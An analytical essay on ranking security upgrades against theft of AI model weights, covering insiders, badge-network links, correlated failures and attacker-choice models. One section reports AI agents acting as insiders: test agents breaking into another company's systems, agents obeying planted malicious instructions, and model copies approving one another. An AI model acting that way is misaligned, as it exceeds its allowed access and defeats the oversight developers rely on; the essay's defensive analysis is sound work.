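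The nuclear security scholars Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan warn against assuming that insiders won't conspire. Their *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014) collects mistakes from nuclear sites and elsewhere, including the 1984 killing of the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi by two of her own bodyguards. They also warn against relying on background checks and against assuming that staff follow the security rules. Insiders had carried out or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances Bunn and Sagan knew.

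Habit is probably a bigger threat to the rule than conspiracy. Someone who approves forty requests a day, all of them legitimate, will eventually stop reading them. The table shows how that affects the gain for the developer with 360 people.

| Chance that the second person lets a theft go ahead | Gain from the rule, in points |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent and always checks) | 5.7 |
| 10% | 5.1 |
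| 50% | 2.9 |
| 90% | 0.6 |

The rule beats halving the outbound limit's breach probability only if the second person would let through fewer than about one theft in six. There appears to be no public data on how often approvers at AI companies miss bad requests, but a developer could measure this by sending its own approvers harmless test requests that they should refuse. Asking for approval less often would probably lower the miss rate, since people check rare requests more carefully than routine ones.

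At 50 people, even a perfect rule gains less than one point, because the insider route accounts for only 1% of the risk. The rule may be worth more if it also stops hackers, since an outsider who has taken over one employee's account would then need a second person's approval. If the rule stopped half the thefts on both routes, it would gain exactly as much as halving the outbound limit's breach probability.

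### More guards, more insiders

So far every added barrier has lowered the risk or left it unchanged. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan argued that adding security forces at nuclear sites can raise the risk. Each new guard could be an insider. Guards may also grow lazy because they expect colleagues to notice what they miss, and managers who feel safer may take more risks.

The headcount formula shows when the first of these effects is larger. Suppose the invented developer has 50 guards, any of whom could let an outsider through both the fence and the hall door. If each guard has a 0.1% chance of being corrupt, that gives the 5% chance of a corrupt guard used earlier. If the developer doubles the force to 100, and this halves the chance that an outsider gets past the fence unaided, the risk from the ordinary on-site route falls from 1% to 0.5%. But the risk from the route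 with a guard's help rises from 1.2% to 2.4%, so the combined risk for the site rises from 2.2% to 2.9%.

One reply is that this result comes from letting any guard open both barriers. If guards can open only the fence, and different people control the hall door, a corrupt guard's accomplice still has to get through the door and the hardware. Doubling the guard force then lowers the combined risk from 1.2% to 1.0%, a smaller improvement than the developer would expect from the fence alone. Guards can also watch one another, which the calculation does not include, although Sagan's point about laziness suggests that they may do it badly.

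I expect the same problem with software. A team that monitors outbound traffic needs privileges on the systems it monitors, and so does whoever maintains the monitoring tools. Before hiring for such a team, a developer should check whether the new staff could let a theft through by themselves, and add them to *n* if they could.

### Insiders outside the commitment

At least one frontier developer, Anthropic, has excluded some insiders from its commitments. In May 2025 it amended a footnote to its safety policy so that the ASL-3 Security Standard, one of the levels of protection the policy defined, no longer covered sophisticated insiders or insiders compromised by a state. Earlier versions had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The 2025 wording may not describe Anthropic's present commitment, because it has revised the policy several times since, and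 the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. But in its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic conceded that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders.

OpenAI describes its scope more broadly. After the recording device came to light, it said its security programme is designed to protect against threats ranging from insiders to nation states. In that statement, OpenAI gave its aims but did not indicate how capable an insider it expects to stop.

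An exclusion like Anthropic's may be more honest than a promise the company can't keep, and it doesn't stop the company from spending money on defenses against insiders. But it becomes a problem if it carries over into a ranking of upgrades. For the developer with 360 people, leaving out the insider route lowers the calculated risk from 10.7% to 5.0% without making the weights any safer. It also omits more than half of the outbound limit's benefit. RAND's SL3 includes insiders, so a developer could meet a standard with this exclusion and still fall short of SL3.

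### AI agents with internal access

Developers increasingly let AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, work on their internal networks. Thiergart and colleagues describe compromised models and misaligned ones (those pursuing aims their developer didn't intend) as "a distinct form of insider threat". They leave specific measures against misaligned models to later versions of their draft, and expect most defences against states to help in the meantime.

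The ranking should probably treat an AI agent as an insider if it has credentials that a thief would want. The model depends on where a route starts and which barriers remain, and an agent that can read the weights starts in the same place as a researcher who can. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, so the danger isn't purely theoretical. An agent can also be a careless insider if it follows malicious instructions in a document that an outsider wrote.

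Agents can also extend the reach of human insiders. According to The Indian Express, a court filing alleges that the OpenAI engineer used an AI tool for employees to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. If an assistant can open files that the employee using it cannot, the employee's route effectively starts from the furthest point the assistant can reach.

The headcount formula doesn't work for AI agents, however. If each of a thousand employees independently has a 0.1% chance of being willing to steal, there is a 63% chance that at least one is willing. A thousand copies of one model aren't independent, because they have the same weights and much the same tendencies. If the model has a 0.1% chance of being disposed to steal, the chance that at least one copy is disposed to steal stays close to 0.1%, but if one is, they probably all are.

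This changes the value of a two-person rule, which requires a human thief to find a willing partner. An agent may already have one if its second approver is another copy of itself. A person would be a better second approver. A model from a different developer might be too, although models trained on similar data may share some faults.

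## Links between the building and the network

The invented developer's map has one route through the building and two over the network, and no route crosses between them. In a real company, the building and the network depend on each other. For example, a server decides whose badge opens the data hall, so an intruder who controls that server may be able to walk in. *Cyber-physical coupling* is a link of this kind, where a breach of the network weakens a physical barrier or a physical breach weakens a network defense.

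### How each side weakens the other

Badge readers, cameras, alarms, and the controls for power and cooling all send signals over networks. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), an American government laboratory, has developed software to find the weaknesses that result. PNNL's *Computer-Implemented Security Evaluation Methods, Security Evaluation Systems, and Articles of Manufacture* attributes the growing overlap to protection equipment exchanging more data with the ordinary company network, separate departments holding the passwords, and outside firms setting some of the firewall rules.

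The probability that an intruder gets through a door therefore depends partly on the network that controls it. The hypothetical developer's hall door fails 20% of the time against an intruder who has to defeat it on the spot, but it always opens for one whom the badge system identifies as an employee.

Alarms have the same weakness. In the earlier data hall example with the faster guards, a network breach that silenced both door sensors would cut the chance of interrupting the intruder from 90% to zero.

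Physical access can also bypass network defences, because most of them stand between the outside world and the machines, and a person in the data hall is already past them. Thiergart and colleagues note that manufacturers of current AI chips leave physical attacks out of the threats they design against, so a chip's built-in protections may not hold against someone who can handle it.

Suppose that an intruder who reaches the invented developer's hall can connect to the environment that holds the weights. He skips the foothold and the separation but must still get past the fence, the hall door, the weight interface and the outbound limit, so he succeeds with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.8%. A cooling engineer with a pass can already get through the fence and the door. If there is a 5% chance that one is willing to take part, this route succeeds with probability 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.5,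 or 1%, the same as the original insider route. The developer should therefore count maintenance staff among the people with access, even if they have no account on any of its computers.

Suppliers can also link the security of the building to that of the network. One contractor may look after both the cameras and the door controllers, so a single dishonest or careless employee could weaken both. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank IAPS, warns that attackers may tamper with cables, cooling or power equipment before it is installed. It considers weaknesses especially urgent where several vendors share responsibility for defence. For links between sites, the draft SL5 standard addresses supplier risk by requiring two encryption devices in a row, each from a different supplier. A developer could likewise use different contractors for its cameras and badge readers, though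 it would then have to vet both.

### A route that neither assessment finds

Many companies assess their buildings and their networks separately. Depoy, Phelan and colleagues pointed out in *Risk assessment for physical and cyber attacks on critical infrastructures* (2005) that separate assessments don't accurately model attacks that involve both, such as hackers turning off an alarm before a break-in.

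Both assessors can do their jobs well and still miss the route. A physical assessor tests the hall door but assumes that the badge system admits only the right people. A network assessor looks at the badge server, finds no weights on it and gives it a low priority. For the invented developer, the physical assessor would report a 1% risk, the network assessor would report 4% for hackers and 1% for insiders, and the combined risk would again be 5.9%.

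Now add a mixed route. An outsider gains a foothold on the company network (0.8) and takes control of the badge system (0.5). He then comes to the site, where he has to pass a check by the guards (0.5). The hall door opens for him (1), and he faces the hardware that protects the stored weights (0.25). This succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.25 = 0.05, or 5%, which makes it the riskiest route on the map. The total becomes

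P = 1 − (0.99 × 0.96 × 0.99 × 0.95) = 0.106

or 10.6%. The two separate assessments would have missed nearly half of it.

The ranking also changes. In the table, upgrading the fence and guards halves both figures that involve guards: the 0.2 on the original on-site route and the 0.5 for the guards' check on the mixed route.

| Gain from halving, in points | Original map | With the mixed route |
|---|---|---|
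| First foothold | 2.0 | 4.3 |
| Fence and guards | 0.5 | 2.8 |
| Protected hardware | 0.5 | 2.8 |
| Badge system | not on the map | 2.4 |
| Outbound limit | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Weight interface | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Separation | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Chance of a willing insider | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hall door | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *Total probability of theft* | *5.9%* | *10.6%* |

The foothold now ranks first because it is a step on both the network route and the mixed route. The fence and guards move from joint last to tied for second with the protected hardware. The outbound limit drops from first place because it isn't on the mixed route. A better hall door still gains only half a point, because a stronger door doesn't stop someone whose badge opens it.

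"Fence and guards" is also now too broad to buy as a single item. A higher fence that doesn't improve the guards' check gains 0.5 points. Halving the chance that a stranger with a working badge gets past the guards gains 2.4 points, and may only require the guards to compare faces with photographs and check visitors against a list.

These positions depend on the badge system's breach probability, which we set at an invented 0.5. The foothold ranks above the outbound limit if that probability is above 0.1, while the fence and guards do so only if it is above 0.4. A developer that has never tested its badge system can therefore be fairly confident about moving the foothold up its list, but it should test the system before spending heavily on guards.

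The formula treats the four routes as independent, but this is only an approximation because the network route and the mixed route both depend on the same foothold. An attacker who fails to get it fails on both. Calculating the two routes together from a single foothold gives a total of 10.57% instead of 10.61%, and the gain from halving the chance of a foothold still rounds to 4.3 points. The error is small because the later barriers stop most attackers. If a foothold always led to theft on both routes, the formula would give a combined risk of 96% for the two, although it could not exceed the 80% chance of getting the foothold.

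### PNNL's combined model

In the invented example, somebody had to think of the mixed route before adding it. *Cyber/Physical Security Vulnerability Assessment Integration* (MacDonald, Clements and colleagues, 2013) describes a program that searches for such routes, the Physical and Cyber Risk Analysis Tool (PACRAT). The team built it at PNNL by adding network components to the detection, delay and response method that physical security engineers already used.

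PACRAT represents a site as a set of areas with paths between them. An area can be a room or a level of access on the network, and some paths run between the two. Paths have a direction, since leaving a building is often easier than entering it. Each path has safeguards with detection probabilities and delays. The simulated attacker moves stealthily until detected, then switches to the fastest approach, trying to finish before the response time runs out.

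PACRAT handles coupling through "actions", which are changes an attacker can make after entering an area. If he reaches the access control server, the program can open every lock that server controls. This has the same effect as setting the invented developer's hall door to 1 on the mixed route. But PACRAT makes the change during the simulation, so the analyst doesn't have to draw the route beforehand. Over many runs, the program records which paths successful attackers used most often.

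MacDonald and colleagues first tried the prototype on an electrical substation, where the attacker had to open a switch by hand or through a computer. In later models, the attacker had to remove an object from a building and escape with it, which is closer to the theft of weights on hardware. They published no success rates for these sites, but they found that one system was much more secure than its operators had thought, because its alarms were separate from its access control. A combined assessment can therefore save money as well as reveal new risks, since some of the links a developer is worried about may not exist.

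The weakest part of PACRAT is its data on networks. Engineers have measured how long physical barriers delay an intruder and how often sensors detect one, but MacDonald and colleagues found that similar figures were not widely available for network safeguards. Their table of illustrative values gives two-factor authentication, a firewall on a computer and a system that controls access to the network the same delay and the same 25% chance of detection. Such different defences are unlikely to perform identically, so a developer couldn't use a ranking based on these numbers to choose which of them to buy.

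The prototype also simulated only one attacker at one site, and couldn't include every system connected to that site. In 2013, comparing possible upgrades was still only planned. The Federal Laboratory Consortium's *Physical and Cyber Risk Analysis Tool (PACRAT)* (2017), a note on an award for the software, credits the tool with recommending prioritised physical and cyber upgrades. There appears to be no published PACRAT study of an AI data centre.

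Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering, looks for losses that arise from the way parts of a system interact, even if no single part breaks. Comer and Young (2026), in *Applying STPA*, used it to plan the defence of an AI data centre against attack by a state. They found that it needed specialists to supply accurate detail and a facilitator to manage departures from the standard process. STPA can help a developer find links between the building and the network, but it can't rank the upgrades because it doesn't produce probabilities.

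### Sandia's studies of cyber-enabled attacks

Sandia has studied how a cyber attack affects the guards, sensors and barriers at nuclear sites. Its scenarios involve armed sabotage of a reactor, so the success rates don't apply to theft from a data centre, but the way the failures combine is more relevant.

Maccarone, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Defensive Cybersecurity Architecture Design Using Force-on-Force Cyber-Physical Modeling*, simulated an attack on an imaginary small reactor. The site had four detection systems: building cameras, fence sensors (including cameras on the guard towers), door sensors and motion detectors. They ran the simulation 600 times for each of the sixteen combinations of working and compromised systems. The table shows some of the results.

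| Detection systems still working | Defenders win |
|---|---|
| All four | 97.8% |
| All except the building cameras | 97.7% |
| All except the fence sensors | 97.2% |
| Door sensors and motion detectors only | 65.2% |
| Motion detectors only | 16.8% |
| None | 16.2% |

Over 600 runs, losing either the building cameras or the fence sensors alone made no difference distinguishable from chance. Losing both lowered the defenders' performance by about 33 points. An analyst who removed one system at a time would conclude that neither mattered much, and would miss the effect of an attack on a network shared by both systems. Maccarone and colleagues therefore gave the cameras and fence sensors the stricter protection and put them in separate network zones, so that an attacker would have to break into both zones. They put the door sensors and motion detectors together in a less protected zone.

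Unexpectedly, the defenders won more often, 99.5% of the time, when the attacker had disabled the door sensors. Maccarone and colleagues suspect that the simulated guards treated door alarms as the top priority and rushed into the attackers' fire. If so, changing the guards' orders might be a better upgrade than buying sensors. The researchers also warn that other buildings, sensor positions and procedures would give different results, and that the simulated defenders never realised a cyber attack was under way.

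*Cyber-Physical Tabletop Exercise for Small Modular Reactor Facilities* (Evans, Sweet and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which attackers began with a cyber attack on the site's protection system and followed it with a physical attack. Each team paired a network specialist with a physical security specialist. In four scenarios, the cyber attack delayed detection but never led to successful sabotage. The guard towers, the lighting and the barriers at the reactor doors didn't depend on the compromised network.

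The attackers benefited from a network without internal divisions, administrator passwords that opened several systems, and a lack of monitoring. Evans and colleagues then repeated one scenario with a team watching the protection network. The team noticed the intrusion before the physical attack, and the guards stopped the attackers at the outer fence without losing anyone. In the original version, the defenders lost a guard and a tower. Monitoring the badge and camera network could therefore improve physical security, although the network team would probably have to pay for it.

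The defenders won all five games, but that record would be compatible with losing as many as 45% of attacks (at 95% confidence), even if all five games had tested the same thing. Evans and colleagues call their own evaluation inconclusive. Sandia has since run similar exercises on three reactor designs, and slides from Sandia National Laboratories (2026) describe physical tabletop exercises as mature but cyber ones as still new and evolving. A data centre without armed guards in towers would also have less to fall back on if its cameras failed.

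A developer can get a first estimate without a simulator. *Effectiveness evaluation of a nuclear facility security system* (2023) reran EASI and the adversary sequence diagram with a cyber attack on one digital part of the protection system, and found that effectiveness fell significantly. Most of the extra work is deciding which detection and delay figures the cyber attack changes.

### Removing the links

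A developer could also remove the links instead of modelling them. If the invented developer separated its badge system completely from the company network, the mixed route would disappear and the total would return to 5.9%. This 4.7-point gain is larger than any in the table.

However, complete separation is hard to achieve. In *Potential Weaknesses in the Cyber Systems of High-Security Physical Protection Systems*, Clem, Atkins and colleagues (2017) report three demonstrations at a representative test site. They defeated detection in each and concluded that isolation alone is not an adequate defence, though real sites may not share the same flaws. Maccarone and colleagues describe a 2023 exercise in which an insider helped to bridge the air gap around a protection system. A team of three then prepared attacks on its cameras, access controls and servers in under a week.

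In that case, isolation means that the attacker needs someone inside instead of a foothold. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an insider or a careless contractor connects the isolated badge system to the outside. The mixed route then succeeds with probability 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.25, or about 0.3%. Isolation gains 4.4 points, which still narrowly beats halving the chance of a foothold. If the chance of such a connection is 10%, isolation gains 4.1 points and the foothold upgrade is better. Isolation may also have side effects. For example, if the staff database no longer updates the badge system automatically, the badges of people who leave might stay valid for longer.

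RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) takes removal much further. It proposes special buildings for inference, which means running a finished model to answer questions, with the aim of protecting the model at SL5. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts and connects them with data diodes, devices that let data pass in only one direction. It keeps features to a minimum and, for the most important parts, uses formal methods, which are mathematical proofs that a component meets its specification. These proofs can rule out whole classes of software error, but they can't show that people will follow procedures, such as guards checking badges.

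In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach, but it now says developers could build these centres with proven technologies. The new claim is narrower because it concerns buildings that only run finished models, which can do without many of the connections that researchers need. RAND also recommends starting on detailed designs and prototypes, so the plan is still some way from a tested product.

RAND's summary of the plan gives no construction or running costs, so a developer can't use it to compare the centre with other upgrades by gain per dollar. It does list operating restrictions, including limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. Because of these restrictions, RAND recommends the centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use. A company that changes its models every few weeks and serves millions of customers would struggle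 to operate under them.

A secure centre also protects only the copy of the weights inside it. If the invented developer moved one copy to a perfectly secure building and kept another in the old data hall, the probability of theft would still be 10.6%, because a thief needs only one copy. To lower that probability, the developer would have to remove the weights from the old hall, or at least keep them there for less time. Either is difficult while the developer is still training the model.

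The draft SL5 standard covers research and training too. Thiergart and colleagues would disconnect the whole development network from outside networks and keep the weights in enclaves within it, each inside a single building. The buildings would follow rules based on ICD 705, the US government's standard for rooms that hold classified information, with shielding against stray signals and double-door entrances that stop one person following another in. All equipment on the network would have to be inside these protected areas, so the standard closes off the building and the network together. The draft leaves open whether long-distance links between sites can be secure against a capable state.

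A mixture of the two approaches seems sensible for most developers. Keeping the alarms separate from the access controls, as at the site PNNL assessed, probably disrupts research far less than disconnecting the researchers. A developer can remove links like the one between alarms and access controls, and estimate probabilities for the links it keeps.

### What existing standards leave out

A developer might hope that a standard for data centres would already cover these links. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares widely used security standards with the needs of a data centre that trains frontier models for a single owner. They include NIST's general catalogue of controls, known as SP 800-53, and the international standard ISO/IEC 27001. The analysis finds much of their content still useful, but concludes that their writers didn't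 have AI training in mind. It identifies six gaps:

- **Traffic inside the centre.** Training moves enormous amounts of data between machines, so inspecting what crosses the outer boundary reveals less than it would in an ordinary company.
- **The management plane.** These are the systems that administrators use to control machines and update their built-in software, and a breach there can spread across a whole cluster.
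- **Hardware and suppliers.** AI centres rely on many specialised components from few vendors, which weakens a buyer's power to demand better security.
- **Checkpoints.** Developers save copies of a model during training in case of a fault, and each copy is portable. Existing standards don't cover access to them well enough.
- **Detection and response.** Ordinary monitoring may not keep up with the volume of data, and shutting down a suspicious system wastes expensive computing time.
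- **Physical security and emanations.** Building controls matter more when the attacker is a state, and few standards outside classified settings deal properly with the stray signals that equipment gives off.

The management plane shows how one of these gaps could change the ranking. IAPS points out that a thief might send weights out through a management network instead of the main one. Suppose the invented developer's outbound limit covers only the main network. The limit's breach probability on the original map then effectively rises from 0.5 to 1, which doubles the network route to 8% and the insider route to 2%. The total rises from 5.9% to 10.7%. Tightening the limit on the main network, which had tied for best upgrade, would not reduce the risk until the developer covered the management network as well.

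The Foundation for American Innovation recommends adapting existing standards through overlays, which add to or adjust a standard's controls for a particular use. Similarly, RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) contains 262 controls adapted from the NIST catalogue.

NIST's first draft on AI data centres still partly separates physical from cyber security. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) covers the computing environment, including its access, management and storage systems, and leaves the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controls, the suppliers and the staff to a related project. A badge server does not fit neatly into either project, because it is a networked computer that controls entry to the building.

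## Attackers who choose, and barriers that fail together

Even when the map includes the links between the building and the network, the formula applied to it rests on three large assumptions: barriers fail independently, each route has a fixed probability whatever the attacker has learned about the other routes, and the map shows every route. A capable state could make all three false, and the effect on the ranking depends on which assumption fails.

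### Barriers with a common cause

Suppose a route has four barriers, and attackers get past each one half the time on average. If the barriers fail independently, an attacker completes the route with probability 0.5⁴, or about 6%. But suppose half of the attackers are experts who breach each barrier with probability 0.9, and the other half are beginners who breach each with probability 0.1. The average for every barrier is still 0.5, but the experts get through all four 66% of the time and the beginners almost never do, so the overall chance is 33%.

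The attacker's skill is a *common cause*, meaning a single factor that makes several barriers fail together. A supplier can be another if two barriers rely on its product.

The formula gives the right answer if each breach probability covers only the attackers who reach that barrier. The first barrier stops half of all attackers, including most of the beginners. Of the attackers who reach the second barrier, 82% get past it, and the figures for the third and fourth are 89% and 90%. Multiplying 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89 × 0.90 gives 33% again. The formula gives the wrong answer if the developer enters four averages over all attackers, which is roughly what experts provide when asked about each barrier separately.

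Averages also don't show which attackers an upgrade stops. Two products could each cut attackers' average chance of passing one barrier from 0.5 to 0.45. If the first stops every beginner but no additional experts, it barely reduces the chance of theft, because the other three barriers were already stopping the beginners. If the second lowers the experts' chance of passing from 0.9 to 0.8, it reduces the chance of theft by 3.6 percentage points. The formula with independent averages would give a reduction of 0.6 points for both.

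Adding a fifth barrier of the same kind would lower the total only from 33% to 30%. A fifth barrier that stopped half of all attackers regardless of skill would lower it to 16%. This difference is a reason to prefer barriers that don't depend on outwitting the attacker. A hardware cap on outgoing data may come fairly close to being such a barrier, since an expert would need as long as a novice to send a large file through it.

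Attacker skill is the easier common cause to handle, because the developer can run the ranking once for each class of attacker and average the results. A shared supplier needs its own entry on the map. Suppose the invented developer's separation and weight interface both rely on login software from one supplier, and there is a 10% chance that the attacker can exploit a flaw in it that opens both. If their breach probabilities remain 0.25 and 0.4 on average, the chance of getting past both rises from 10% to 15%. This raises the network route's risk from 4% to 6% and the total risk from 5.9% to 7.9%.

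Halving the chance of a foothold would then gain 2.9 points. Halving the chance that the separation is breached would gain only 1.6 if the better product still used the same login software, although the two upgrades tied on the original map. Changing the supplier for one of the two barriers would gain 2.0 points without making either barrier stronger on average. A ranking that scores each barrier separately would value that upgrade at zero.

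### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Those 2.0 points depend on two suppliers making different mistakes. Software engineers once hoped that separate teams would do the same in *N-version programming*, where each team writes the same program and a vote among the versions decides the output. Knight and Leveson tested this in 1984 and reported the results in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

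Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million further cases and compared the results with those of a program that had already been through several million tests.

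Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more versions failed on the same case 1,255 times. If failures were independent, their individual failure rates would predict only about 126 such cases. In two cases, eight versions failed at once.

Programs from the two universities often failed together, so a shared classroom doesn't explain the pattern. Some of the shared faults came from plausible misunderstandings of the mathematics. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which isn't true when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees. When Knight and Leveson asked the programmers which parts had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

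Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result came from one small program, written mostly by people with little professional experience. They concluded only that the gain in reliability from using multiple versions may be smaller than it would be if the versions failed independently, not that multiple versions are useless. Supporters of the technique still criticised the study, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of them had misdescribed it.

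The tenfold excess can't be applied directly to a developer's barriers. A door and a firewall have much less in common than two programs written from one specification, so their failures should be less closely related. But the experiment used random test cases, while an attacker looks for cases where several defences fail. The experiment is probably most relevant to two software barriers with the same job, such as login systems from different suppliers. It may become more relevant as language models write more of the code. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), cheap generated code has already led people to experiment with many versions of one program. If the same model writes both barriers, I expect them to share at least some mistakes.

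Developers also can't use tests to show that their barriers fail independently. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence where the required failure rates are extremely low, because joint failures would be too rare to count. Barriers around weights needn't be that reliable, but a developer also has far fewer than a million tests.

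Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, found that attempts to quantify AI risks tend to overlook dependencies between events. One tool they review is the Bayesian network, a diagram in which each event's probability depends on the events that influence it. A Bayesian network for the invented developer would show the supplier's flaw once, with arrows to both barriers.

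### An attacker who picks the easiest route

The base example assumes a separate attacker for each route. A single attacker who could use any route would pick the network, where the chance of success is 4%, so the earlier worst-route ranking applies. At first, fence and insider upgrades don't reduce the risk of theft. Once two network upgrades have brought all three routes to 1%, no single upgrade reduces it.

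A developer following a list of single gains might then stop too early. If it has bought the foothold and separation upgrades, it could still bring all three routes down to 0.5% by halving the breach probabilities of both the outbound limit and the fence. Neither purchase helps without the other, because the limit covers only the network and insider routes and the fence covers only the third.

Real attackers can choose targets quite freely over a network. The Cloud Security Alliance argues that selecting a target takes almost no effort, since one engineer or automated tool can scout thousands of systems in seconds, and it expects AI to make the scouting more accurate. Switching between hacking, bribery and break-ins is harder. A criminal group may be good at only one of them, while a leading state can probably attempt all three.

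Attackers can also choose when to act. Suppose the network route has a 2% chance of success on most days but 42% on one day in twenty, perhaps during maintenance. The average is 4%, but an attacker who can recognise a bad day and wait for it has a 42% chance. Against that attacker, the developer would gain more by improving security on the bad days than on the others.

### Models in which the attacker moves second

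*Defending Critical Infrastructure* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2006), by operations researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School, describes several models that account for the attacker's choice. In an *attacker–defender model*, the attacker decides which parts of a system to destroy, and the system's operator then runs what is left as well as possible. In a *defender–attacker model*, the defender first spends a budget on protection, and the attacker then sees the result and picks the best attack. In a three-stage model that combines the two, the defender protects the system, the attacker damages it, and the defender operates what remains.

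Theft suits the defender–attacker version, since there is no damaged system to run afterwards. The developer would look for the affordable set of upgrades that gives the smallest value of

max over routes (∏p)

where ∏p is again the product of the breach probabilities along a route, after the upgrades. Taking logarithms turns each product into a sum. Finding the easiest route then becomes the same problem as finding the shortest way across a road map, which computers solve quickly even for large maps.

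The researchers applied this to people crossing the border near Yuma, Arizona. An infiltrator who knew the defences and took the safest route had a 4% chance of being detected. Adding a checkpoint, an observation post, two road patrols, a helicopter and sensors on up to 15 stretches of road raised that to only 7%, because the infiltrator could see these measures and go around them. A second checkpoint raised it to 11%. One hidden sensor field and two surprise roadblocks, placed on the route the infiltrator would have chosen, raised it to 60%.

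The researchers acknowledge that the absolute figures are doubtful, but they consider the comparison plausible. They also expected infiltrators to catch on eventually. An AI developer could still conclude that a sensor loses much of its value once attackers know where it is, and that a ranked list of the developer's weaknesses is worth stealing. Insiders make both the sensor locations and the list hard to keep secret for long.

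Brown and colleagues object to ranked lists in principle, because a list adds items one at a time and the best set of three purchases may share nothing with the best set of two. In their example, a town with one bomb-disposal truck should station it in the centre, while a town with two should probably put them in two other places.

A test model of an electricity grid shows the cost of ignoring attackers' ability to change targets. Attackers can cut four lines, and the defender can protect eight. With no protection, the worst attack costs about $915,000 an hour. A planner might start by protecting the four lines in that attack, then place the other four protections as well as possible. The attackers then switch to other lines, and the cost is $538,000 an hour. The best plan protects only two of the original four lines and reduces the cost to $421,000, so the first plan's cost is 28% higher.

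A developer would need several inputs for a model like this:

- a map of the routes, with a breach probability for every barrier before and after each upgrade
- the price of each upgrade and the total budget
- what the attacker wants and how many attacks it can afford
- what the attacker knows, which the researchers set to everything, because a less informed attacker can only do less damage

The attacker–defender approach calculates which route the attacker will prefer, so nobody has to guess it. It still needs estimates of all the other uncertain numbers. The border model also assumes that detections are independent, so it accounts for an attacker who chooses but not for barriers that fail together. In 2006 the team couldn't yet solve the three-stage model for a full-size grid. *Solving Defender-Attacker-Defender Models for Infrastructure Defense* (Alderson, Brown and colleagues, 2011) described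 a realistic version for a transport network.

### Attackers who try again

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and there are *n* independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table applies this to the network route at its present 4%, and after one or two upgrades that each halve it.

| Attempts | At 4% | At 2% | At 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 2% | 1% |
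| 10 | 34% | 18% | 10% |
| 100 | 98% | 87% | 63% |

With a single attempt, the first upgrade gains twice as much as the second. With a hundred attempts, the first gains about 12 points and the second about 23. So under heavy attack, one good upgrade may seem disappointing and the next may be worth more, whereas in the base example the gains diminish.

Hackers in another country can also try repeatedly at little risk to themselves, whereas a burglar who fails may go to prison. If ten separate groups each try the network route once in a year, while the other two routes each keep their original 1% chance of theft, halving the chance of a foothold lowers the overall chance of theft by 14.9 percentage points, and halving the fence's breach probability lowers it by 0.3. The foothold upgrade now reduces the chance of theft about 45 times as much as the fence upgrade, up from four times in the base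 example.

Independence is a more reasonable assumption for those ten attempts, which come from different groups, than for ten attempts by one group. On the earlier route with experts and beginners, ten independent attempts at 33% each would succeed at least once 98% of the time. If a single attacker makes all ten, the chance is about 50%, because an expert almost certainly gets in and a beginner almost certainly doesn't. Failed attempts may also alert the developer, so *n* depends partly on how quickly the developer notices them.

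### Routes nobody listed

RAND's Sella Nevo, who led its work on protecting weights, doubts that anyone can list all the routes to the weights. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, he told Luisa Rodriguez that computer systems have millions of physical and conceptual components. He estimated that an organisation has never heard of about 98% of the components embedded in its infrastructure, and said a great many could undermine its security if they failed. The 98% figure was a remark in conversation, not a measurement, and most of those components presumably lead nowhere near the weights, but an attacker needs only one that does.

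His main example is the attack on the software company SolarWinds, which began in 2019 and which investigators attribute to Russian intelligence. The attackers corrupted the company's updates to install a backdoor, a hidden way in, at 18,000 organisations. They chose about 200 of these to exploit, including Microsoft and the Pentagon, and went undetected for roughly 14 months. Few of the victims would have drawn an attack route that began with a routine SolarWinds update. The update was also a common cause of failure, since it let the attackers past defences at thousands of organisations at once.

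Suppose the invented developer has overlooked a route with a 20% chance of success that shares no barriers with the others. The true total chance of theft is then 24.7%, and closing every listed route would still leave a 20% chance. As with the smaller missing route earlier, the listed upgrades stay in the same order, but each lowers the total by only four-fifths as much as the developer calculated.

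The ranking does go wrong for measures that can close routes nobody has identified. Keeping fewer copies of the weights is one such measure, because it removes every route to the deleted copies. If deleting spare copies cut the chance of success on every route by a quarter, the developer's map would show a gain of 1.5 points, less than the gain from halving any barrier on the network route. With the unlisted route's 20% chance of success included, the gain is 5.9 points, three times the gain from the outbound limit. Deleting copies would still rank higher if the unlisted route had only a 5% chance of success.

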